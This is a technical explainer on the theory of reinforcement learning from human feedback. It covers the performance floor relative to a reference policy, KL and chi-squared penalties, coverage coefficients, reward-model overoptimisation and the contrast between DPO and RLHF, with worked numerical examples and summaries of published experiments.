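# What reinforcement learning from human feedback guarantees relative to a reference policy, and how the guarantee weakens after deployment

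## What RLHF guarantees, and relative to what

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, because a good text predictor reproduces bad answers as readily as good ones. They train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the human judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI researchers assembled most of the current method for applying RLHF to language models in 2019 and 2020.

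A reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, and training for high scores will run into some of its mistakes. RLHF still comes with a mathematical guarantee. Under stated conditions, the trained model's average score over the training prompts is at least that of the model it started from, minus an approximation error. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it doesn't show how large the error is, which is the harder problem.

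### From comparisons to a trained policy

The theory treats a language model as a *policy*, written π, which assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A whole response counts as a single action, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y given x.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model on prompts paired with good responses. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. RLHF starts from π_ref and penalizes the trained policy for diverging from it.

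Next, people compare responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. Asking for a choice works better than asking for a score. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

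To turn choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r*(x, y₁)) / (exp(r*(x, y₁)) + exp(r*(x, y₂)))

The true reward, r*, is the score that the people whose judgement counts would give a response. Nobody observes it directly. Only the gap between two rewards matters in the formula. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 0.2 means that labellers choose the better response 55% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they do so 95% of the time. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is a convenient assumption about people.

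Developers then fit the learned reward, r̂. They typically take a copy of the supervised model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the labellers' choices.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes responses to the training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in the form that has been standard for years: choose π to maximise

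F(π) = E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π means the average over training prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. In practice the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

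Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation. The idea came from slightly earlier work on dialogue. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) used a pretrained model as an anchor in the same way, and human raters scored the anchored chatbots significantly higher than the unanchored ones.

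### Why the reference policy sets a floor

Write J(π) for the average *true* reward of a policy: draw a prompt from the training distribution ρ, draw a response from π, take r*, and average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use J in this sense. (Song and colleagues put the KL penalty inside J, so a bound from one paper does not carry over unchanged to the other.)

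Write e = r̂ − r* for the error of the reward model on a given prompt and response. The whole argument turns on one observation, which is that the reference policy is itself a candidate in the maximisation. It is at distance zero from itself, so its penalty is zero and F(π_ref) = E_ref[r̂]. An optimiser that finds the best policy must return something that scores no lower. Let π̂ be the policy that training actually returns, and let δ be the optimisation error, meaning any shortfall from the best attainable F. Then

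E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂] − δ

Now replace r̂ by r* + e on both sides. The left side becomes J(π̂) + E_π̂[e] − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref), and the right side J(π_ref) + E_ref[e] − δ. Rearranging gives

**J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − (E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e]) − δ**

The KL term has a plus sign because the optimiser moves the policy away from the reference only when the gain in learned reward covers the penalty. A policy that has moved far has therefore gained at least as much learned reward as the penalty it incurred. This doesn't mean that moving away from the reference is good in itself, and whether the gain is real depends on the bracketed term.

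The bracket measures how much more the reward model overrates the new policy than the old one. An error that raises both scores equally does no harm. But optimisation selects for high r̂, and a response can have a high r̂ because either r* or e is high. So the bracket will usually be positive, and it can grow as training goes on.

The term δ drops out of the inequality for the floor if F(π̂) is at least as high as F(π_ref), however far π̂ may be from the true maximum. A developer can check this directly by sampling from both policies, averaging the learned rewards and estimating the KL. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies one reason why optimisers stall. When a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that a policy is likely to produce, the objective is flat, and the time needed for a fixed gain grows at least as fast as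 the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. This can happen even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. But a policy that stalls in this way is still close to π_ref, so it keeps the floor even though it misses the improvement.

The same comparison with the reference also limits the policy's KL divergence from it. The penalty β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) cannot exceed the gain in learned reward, which is at most 2R when the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, so KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. Song and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the same step.

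A reward error cancels out if it is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose that the reward model scores every response to a certain prompt five points too high. Comparisons cannot reveal this error, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt and the five points cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula. Song and colleagues note that comparisons can at best yield a reward model that is accurate up to a constant c(x) for each prompt. (They state their theorems for the stricter case in which c(x) is zero, but remark that their RLHF result also holds without that restriction.) Both policies answer the same prompts, so c(x) adds the same average to E_π̂[e] and E_ref[e] and cancels in the bracket.

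The learned reward has no natural zero point, which is a good reason to state the guarantee relative to a reference policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) instead compares one policy's learned objective with its true objective. The KL penalty cancels in that comparison, leaving E_π̂[e], which would still include any constant shift in the reward. A policy's lead of 0.1 over the reference is meaningful wherever the zero point lies, whereas a learned reward of 0.8 means little until someone fixes that point. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by convention, so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

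### Three responses, worked through

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses. A is adequate, B is better, and C is bad but gets the highest score from the reward model. The reference policy almost never produces C.

With no restriction on the policy, F is maximized by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) and many earlier papers use this closed form. At β = 0.1, the weights before rescaling are 0.60·e⁵ ≈ 89.0 for A, 0.399·e⁷ ≈ 437.6 for B and 0.001·e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0 for C. Halving β doubles the exponents, which raises C's weight to about 485,000, slightly more than B's 480,000.

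| Response | π_ref | r* | r̂ | π̂ at β = 0.1 | π̂ at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.798 | 0.491 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.496 |

The reference policy has a true score of 0.60·0.5 + 0.399·0.7 = 0.579. The terms of the inequality, with δ = 0 because the optimum is exact, are these:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
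| Average learned reward (reference: 0.580) | 0.680 | 0.846 |
| KL(π̂‖π_ref) | 0.488 | 3.128 |
| β·KL | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e] | 0.039 | 0.495 |
| Floor from the inequality | 0.589 | 0.241 |
| Actual true score J(π̂) | 0.639 | 0.350 |

At β = 0.1, training works as intended. It moves most of the probability from A to B and raises the true score, and even the floor is above the reference policy's score. No other β does much better with this reward model; the best true score is about 0.641. At β = 0.05, the average learned reward is higher still, but the true score is far below its starting value. The true score equals its starting value at a β just under 0.07.

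The inequality holds in both columns, since 0.639 ≥ 0.589 and 0.350 ≥ 0.241. The second policy is a bad one and breaks no theorem, because the error term is large enough to swallow the floor. Anyone who hears "RLHF never does worse than the reference, up to an approximation error" should keep the second column in mind. (The gap between the last two rows is no accident either. For an exact optimum it equals β·KL(π_ref‖π̂), the divergence with the two policies swapped.)

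The reward model in this example is also very good by the usual standard, with a mean squared error of 0.001 on responses from the reference policy, all of it from C. If developers draw pairs from π_ref for labelling, only about one pair in 500 contains C, so the labels provide almost no evidence about it. A KL of 3.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) would not cause concern, since Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats in one experiment.

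### KL and χ², two measures of distance

At β = 0.05, the policy produces C about 496 times as often as the reference does. The KL penalty allows this because it depends on the logarithm of that ratio, and the natural log of 496 is only 6.2.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is a stricter measure. It is the variance of the ratio π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) when y is sampled from the reference policy. For the good and bad policies above, it is 2.25 and 245.6, more than a hundredfold increase, while KL increases about sixfold. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define χ² as half this variance, which changes the constants in their results.

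Their paper argues for adding a χ² term to the KL penalty. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can make a response up to roughly exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where R is the range of the reward. Adding the χ² term lowers this limit to the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit falls from about 485 million to about 21.

In the example, with their halved χ² as the only penalty and β still at 0.05, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.992 and C a probability of 0.008, for a true score of 0.694. Because the two penalties may not have the same strength at the same β, we can also compare how far β can be lowered before the true score falls below the reference's. The limit is about 0.0018 under χ² and about 0.069 under KL. The example has only three hand-picked responses, so it proves nothing about language models. The general reason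 for the difference is that χ² tracks how far a reward model's accuracy on the labelled data carries over to a new policy, which theorists express as a coverage coefficient.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are rare but not very rare, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL close to zero, while their true reward is no higher than the base model's. Such a policy very occasionally gives a response that the reward model vastly overrates, and otherwise behaves like the base model. So even a tiny KL does not, by itself, keep the bracket small. The result requires errors with no practical upper limit, and the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed. The policies in this result also only fail to improve on the base model, whereas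 the example's second policy ends up well below it.

### An older form of the same bound

Bounds of the form "new value is at least old value minus error" are older than language models. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from one that was already in the literature. An agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards, which are discounted by a factor γ per step. If we estimate the value of each state under the current policy with an error of at most ε, then switch to the policy that looks best by those estimates, the new policy's value from every state is at least the old policy's value minus 2γε/(1 − γ).

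The factor of 2 has a counterpart in RLHF. If |e| never exceeds ε, the bracket E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e] is at most 2ε, because the new policy can be overrated by up to ε and the reference policy underrated by up to ε. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 5% of the reward range, however, the older bound permits a loss of 90% of the range.

Kakade and Langford's remedy was to change the policy less at each step. In their method, conservative policy iteration, the agent follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. The expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible damage grows with α², so a small enough step must help. If A is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits, and R is the largest possible reward, then choosing α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration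 Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the approach to approximate value functions.

The KL penalty is conservative in the same spirit, but it guards against errors in the reward. Kakade and Langford's agent sees its real rewards but misestimates long-run value, whereas in RLHF, as Kwa and colleagues observe, the advantage estimates are accurate and the reward is wrong. Small steps are therefore less reassuring in RLHF, because if the learned reward points the wrong way, a step of any size makes the policy worse. RLHF has no equivalent of the improvement guaranteed in the 2002 paper, only the floor with an error term.

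The 2002 paper also distinguishes two distributions of starting states. The improvement holds for an agent that starts from states drawn from μ, which the designer picks for good exploration, but the agent's real task starts from another distribution, D. Kakade and Langford warn that the best policy for μ within a restricted class may do poorly on D. RLHF has the same problem at deployment, with prompts in place of starting states.

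### What the floor covers

Every average in the bold inequality is taken over ρ, the training prompts. The step that compares F(π̂) with F(π_ref) depends on this, because the optimiser compared them only on those prompts. Razin and colleagues write the objective as an average over a fixed training set, which is what developers optimise, so even new prompts of the same kind require an additional argument about sampling. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. When users in deployment send prompts from a different distribution ρ′ (prompt shift), the derivation fails, because π̂ may have a lower F than π_ref on those prompts and the reward model's errors may differ in size.

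The floor also applies only to the average over prompts. If 99 prompts in 100 gain 0.05 and the hundredth loses a full point, the mean rises by about 0.04 and the inequality still holds. The closed form used in the example works prompt by prompt, so an optimiser with complete freedom would satisfy the inequality at each prompt separately, with that prompt's own error in the bracket. But real networks share their weights across prompts, so an update that helps on common prompts can hurt on rare ones. The floor also averages over responses to the same prompt, so a policy can meet it with many slightly better responses and a few terrible ones.

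The guarantee is also measured by a reward model that learns what labellers chose, and labellers take shortcuts. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Their labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On four-way choices between summaries, labellers and researchers agreed 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among researchers and 25% by chance. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that satisfying the labellers who supplied the training data does not show that their evaluations capture what matters. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely, and those labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairwise choices.

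One can account for such a mismatch in two ways. If r* means the labellers' own reward, the floor holds, but only as measured by that reward. If r* means the judgement of somebody better informed, the labellers' bias becomes part of e, and more comparisons from the same labellers will never reveal it.

Finally, the floor is relative to the reference policy. If that policy invents facts in one answer out of ten, the floor is low, and RLHF could satisfy the inequality without changing that rate. In practice, RLHF has often done much better than the floor. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' largest RLHF model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, and to 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. This is an almost direct comparison of π̂ with π_ref, except that the researchers evaluated both models at temperature zero, always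 taking the most probable next token, whereas the inequality concerns policies that sample. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate over the human-written ones by about five percentage points.

### Three comparators

Theorems about RLHF differ in the policy against which they measure π̂, and the choice of comparator changes what a result is worth.

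The reference policy is the weakest comparator. The inequality above gives the guarantee relative to π_ref, and it requires no assumption that π_ref performs well.

A more demanding comparator is any policy that the reference covers well, which loosely means one whose typical responses π_ref already produces reasonably often. Huang, Zhan and colleagues bound J(π*) − J(π̂) for every comparator π* at once, with an error that grows with that comparator's coverage coefficient. The reference covers itself perfectly, so a bound of this kind also applies to π_ref, and they note that the learned policy "is never much worse than" it. A guarantee relative to π_ref alone is weaker, because a policy can match the reference and still be much worse than another policy that the reference covers well.

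The third comparator is the optimum, the policy with the highest true reward. Add a fourth response D to the example, with a true reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a billion. The optimum always answers D. No labeller has seen D, so a training method that relies on their labels has no basis for preferring it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for a single prompt in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. For any algorithm, there are cases in which its shortfall is at least a quarter of √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error of the reward model). Some papers use "the optimal policy" to mean a comparator closer to the reference policy. In the theorem of Song and colleagues, it is the best policy under the KL-penalised true reward, and the penalty keeps that policy near π_ref.

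Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty has a firm guarantee against only the first of these comparators. Song and colleagues conjecture that it cannot have a meaningful guarantee against every well-covered policy, because a modest KL still allows enormous probability ratios. The example fits this conjecture. The policy that always answers B is well covered, with a coefficient of 1/0.399, or about 2.5, and has a true score of 0.7. With a reward-model error of 0.001, the square-root expression is 0.05. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy trails always-B by 0.06, close to that value. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy trails by 0.35, while the χ²-penalised policy trails by 0.006.

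## The coverage theorem: why the guarantee holds on training prompts

The basic inequality does not bound how much more the reward model overrates the trained policy than the reference policy. Human comparisons show how accurate the reward model is on the responses that people compared, but training moves the policy towards other responses. Song and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall by limiting how far the policy can move. If the reward model has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference policy, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C·√ε, where C is a coverage coefficient.

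### Global and local coverage

If a policy gives some response 50 times as often as π_ref does, any error on that response counts 50 times as much in an average over that policy as in an average over π_ref. Coverage coefficients put an upper bound on this ratio.

*Global coverage* holds if π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C_glo for every policy π, every training prompt x and every response y. One such policy always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so C_glo is one divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives any response to a training prompt. For a language model, this makes C_glo too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and summaries of 53 tokens (the maximum length in Song and colleagues' experiment), there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses, so at least one must have a probability of about 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less.

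*Local KL-ball coverage* applies only to policies whose average KL divergence from π_ref is within a fixed radius. C is the largest ratio that any of these policies reaches. It never exceeds C_glo, and it grows with the radius.

The local condition is useful because RLHF keeps its policy inside such a ball. As the comparison with the reference policy showed, the KL penalty cannot exceed the gain in learned reward. If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, then KL(π̂‖π_ref) is at most 2R′/β.

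### From a small reward error to a small gap

Song and colleagues use the penalised true reward J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), and π* is the policy that maximises it.

J_β differs from the training objective F only in using r* where F uses r̂, so J_β(π) = F(π) − E_π[e]. Subtracting one policy's value from the other's gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = F(π*) − F(π̂) + E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

Training produces π̂ by maximising F, so F(π*) − F(π̂) is zero or negative and we can drop it. This leaves the difference between two average errors. To bound it, we draw one response y from π̂ and another, y′, from π* for the same prompt x. The difference is the average of e(x, y) − e(x, y′), which is at most the square root of the average of (e(x, y) − e(x, y′))².

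Now comes the step that uses coverage. Each policy makes any response at most C times as likely as π_ref does, so the pair (y, y′) is at most C² times as likely as it would be if both responses came from π_ref. The average square therefore grows by a factor of at most C². For two independent reference responses, the average squared difference in error is at most 2ε. Taking the square root gives

**J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C·√(2ε)**

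This works only if both policies lie inside the KL ball. The optimum π* is inside it if the true reward stays within the same limit R′ as the learned reward.

A bound relative to the reference policy follows directly. The KL penalty is zero for π_ref, so J_β(π_ref) = J(π_ref), and J_β(π*) is at least this large by the definition of π*. Therefore J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − C·√(2ε), which is the basic inequality with its error term bounded.

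If we only want to compare π̂ with π_ref, we can get a tighter bound by using π_ref in place of π* in the same argument. Only π̂'s response then needs reweighting, which removes one factor of C from under the square root, so the error term is at most √(2Cε). For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this lowers the bound from about 45 to about 1.4.

Those are the values for the three-response example with the overrated response C. The reference policy gives C with probability 0.001, so the global coefficient is 1,000. The local coefficient is no smaller, because the theorem's ball contains every possible policy. Even a policy that always gives C has a KL of only 6.9 nats, while the ball's radius is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.05. Rewards in the example run from 0 to 1, so a ceiling of 1.4 is useless. Using the ratios that the two trained policies actually reach (about 40 and 496) lowers the ceilings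 to 0.28 and 1.00, compared with true error terms of 0.039 and 0.495. These ceilings rise with the true errors but are well above them.

### What each assumption does

The theorem assumes that learned rewards are bounded. If the reward model could give some response an unlimited score, the optimal policy would produce that response almost always, however rare it was under π_ref, and no KL limit would hold. Song and colleagues consider unlimited rewards unrealistic for RLHF because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. A language model can be designed to meet this assumption.

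*Bradley–Terry preferences with a bounded true reward.* The coverage argument itself never mentions human choices. It takes ε as given, and the preference model explains how comparisons could make ε small. Song and colleagues cite a lemma under which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the *difference* between two responses' rewards is at most

c·κ²·log(|𝓡|/δ)/N

N is the number of comparisons, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions that the training procedure chooses among, c is a constant, and κ measures how strongly the Bradley–Terry curve bends. So ε falls as 1/N and the gap as 1/√N. The proof uses only errors in reward differences, so bounding those errors is enough. The bound on the true reward affects κ because very large reward differences are nearly impossible to tell apart using labellers' choices. At a difference of 10, labellers choose the better response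 99.995% of the time.

If preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no r* exists for the reward model to approach. Even when r* exists, the reward model may be unable to express it. For linear reward models, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) find in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that this limitation leaves RLHF with a constant extra error that more data does not remove.

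The lemma's rate also gives no useful number for a neural network. For a reward model with 1.4 billion 16-bit parameters, log|𝓡| is about 15.5 billion. Dividing that by the 92,900 comparisons in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment gives about 167,000, before the constants. Real reward models generalise far better than this figure suggests, so developers have to estimate the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons.

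The theorem assumes that the labelled prompts come from ρ, because both ε and the gap are averages over ρ. If they come from elsewhere, a small average error on them is weak evidence that errors are small on the prompts where the policy trains. The theorem also assumes that the compared responses come from π_ref. Song and colleagues note that developers often use comparisons collected earlier, from other models. The relevant ratio is then between the policy and those models. A developer can satisfy this assumption by sampling fresh pairs from π_ref on the training prompts, but those pairs need new labels.

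The proof assumes that the optimiser succeeds. It drops the term F(π*) − F(π̂), which is at most zero because π̂ maximises F. If training stops δ short of the maximum, the error bound grows by δ. We can't measure δ for a language model because we don't know the maximum. The lower bound relative to the reference policy requires only that F(π̂) ≥ F(π_ref), which is easier to check.

### A small KL can hide a large C

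The theorem's weak point is the local coefficient C, which Song and colleagues note is always finite but can be very large. At a KL of K, a response's probability ratio can be as large as about exp(K/π(y|x)). They warn that errors can therefore grow exponentially as the policy moves away from π_ref, and they *assume* that C is reasonably small.

Take a policy that raises the probability of one response and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. A KL of 1 nat allows the following:

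| Probability of the response under the new policy | Ratio to its probability under π_ref |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 57,000 |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10⁴³ |

In the second row, the reference policy gives the response less than twice in a million attempts. A reward model that overrates this response by a full point, and is otherwise perfect, has a mean squared error below 0.000002. Yet the new policy gives the response one time in ten, so the error inflates its average score by 0.1. The ratio in the third row is far larger, but the new policy gives that response only one time in a hundred, so a one-point error inflates the average score by at most 0.01. The coefficient C is the largest ratio, regardless of how often the response occurs, which is one reason the theorem's bound can be much larger than the actual error. An average of the ratios, such as the χ² divergence, takes that frequency into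 account.

### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It inverts the closed form of the optimal policy, so that the policy defines an implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to the human comparisons without sampling from it.

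Under global coverage, DPO's gap is also of order C_glo·√ε, but Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without such coverage. They point out that the usual argument for DPO's equivalence to RLHF, which many researchers have asserted, requires the implicit reward to be exactly right for every response. Supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average over the kind of data used in training, which is enough under global coverage.

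The counterexample has three responses, and π_ref produces only the first two. The optimal policy also never produces the third. Lowering the implicit reward of both covered responses by √ε from its value under the optimal policy makes the mean squared error exactly ε. This multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the new policy puts 27% of its probability on a response that the reference policy never produces.

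The change does not affect DPO's loss, which depends on the difference between the log ratios of two compared responses. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves that difference unchanged. RLHF would penalize the change because it computes the KL penalty on responses drawn from the current policy. The penalty would be infinite the first time the policy produced the third response.

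The proof shows that some policy compatible with an accurate implicit reward has J_β = −∞. The infinity comes entirely from the KL term, and in true reward the policy loses at most 27% of the reward range. Real language models give every string of tokens some tiny probability, so the penalty is very large instead of infinite. The proof doesn't show that DPO training will find such a policy, but nothing in DPO's loss steers training away from it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that no theory guarantees how much a decrease in DPO's loss raises the expected reward.

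Both methods in Song and colleagues' analysis learn from the same fixed set of comparisons. The online method also generates new responses, but nobody labels them; they are used to measure how far the policy has moved. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, therefore gives a misleading account of the theorem when it attributes the difference between the methods to exploration, saying that online methods can discover good responses missing from the dataset because they generate their own data.

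Labelling new samples is a separate improvement. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a version of DPO that repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's own responses. It proves that any learner whose comparisons come only from the base policy needs at least an amount of data proportional to a coverage coefficient, and it finds an exponential gap between such learners and the on-policy version.

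Theory doesn't always favour RLHF over DPO, either. Nika and colleagues compare the two with linear rewards and policies whose log probabilities are linear in a set of features. Apart from a term for the KL penalty that both methods share, RLHF's gap is of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. With β of order √(d_P/n), DPO's term becomes √(d_P/n), so the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. If the true reward isn't linear, adjusting β can also reduce DPO's extra error, but not RLHF's. These bounds also have coverage coefficients, but they measure coverage of features, a much milder requirement than coverage of every response.

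### Adding the missing penalty: HyPO

DPO doesn't measure its KL, so Song and colleagues test whether measuring it helps. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the labelled comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. They show that DPO with a hard limit of 2R′/β on its KL would satisfy the local-coverage theorem. HyPO approximates that limit with its penalty.

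They trained two Pythia models (open models from the research group EleutherAI) on the Reddit summarisation task, with three random seeds each, and had GPT-4 judge 600 summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
| | HyPO | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
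| | HyPO | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

KL falls sharply at both model sizes, by much more than it varies between seeds. The win rates are less certain, since the smaller model's gain is about four points and the standard deviation is about 2.5 points for each method. When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data, DPO drifted further from the reference than HyPO did.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answers to user instructions, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO had an extra penalty on response length in this experiment, so the KL term may not explain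 all of its advantage over DPO. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory does not fully explain why online RLHF works, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

The divergences in the table are also too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee in practice. A policy with an average log ratio of 27 nats must make some response at least e²⁷ times as likely as the reference does, a factor of more than 500 billion. So C is at least that large even for the most conservative policy in the table. To keep even the smaller error term, √(2Cε), below one unit of reward, the reward model's mean squared error would have to be below about 10⁻¹², and no reward model trained on human choices comes close. Coverage of individual responses explains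 why RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks, but it cannot explain why RLHF works on language models.

### Coverage of features

What a reward model learns from one polite, accurate summary also affects how it scores similar summaries. The definitions so far don't account for this, because they treat every response as unrelated to every other.

Song and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both online RL and DPO raised the probability of that unseen best response and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

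*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y), so learning the reward means learning d weights. The ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate of those weights has an error of order √(d/n) in directions where the compared responses differed, but it can be badly wrong in other directions.

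A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response will favor responses whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. Maximum likelihood gives it a high score, and further comparisons among other responses won't correct that score. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases such a policy has an expected gap of at least 0.1 however large n becomes, even though the data cover enough for a better method to succeed.

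The better method, pessimism, scores each response by a low estimate of its reward, subtracting more where the data are thin. A response whose reward was overestimated by chance then loses its lead, and the gap falls to order √(d/n). With d = 2,000 features and n = 92,900 comparisons, this is about 0.15, which is small enough to be informative, though the constants could still make the bound too large to be useful.

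Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model trained with RLHF, can supply this pessimism. Song and colleagues doubt this, and the table of ratios above supports them. A policy can multiply a response's probability by 57,000 with a KL divergence of only one nat from the reference policy, so the penalty isn't very pessimistic about rare responses. Song and colleagues also point out that the explicitly pessimistic algorithm with the strongest guarantee is computationally intractable for language models.

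These results all concern errors in the reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026) instead assumes that the true reward is available and only prompts are limited. It studies how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new prompts from the same distribution. The proof uses *algorithmic stability*, the property that swapping one training prompt for another barely changes the policy's penalised score on any prompt. If this property holds, the average score on the training set reliably estimates the average over the whole distribution.

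Stability here depends on a *feature coverage* assumption. The features of any prompt and response must lie almost entirely within the directions in which responses to the training prompts vary, and the part outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The gap to the optimum is then of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend directly on the number of features. The constant still grows when responses vary very little along some of the covered directions.

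The same n^(−1/2) rate extends to policies that gradient methods find, so the guarantee doesn't assume a perfect optimiser, but reaching that rate takes many training steps. Gradient ascent on the full dataset adds an error of order T^(−1/4) after T steps, and the stochastic version, which is closer to what developers run, adds an error of order T^(−1/8). Matching n^(−1/2) therefore takes about n² steps on the full dataset and about n⁴ with the stochastic version. For 10,000 prompts, the stochastic version would need on the order of 10¹⁶ steps. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions.

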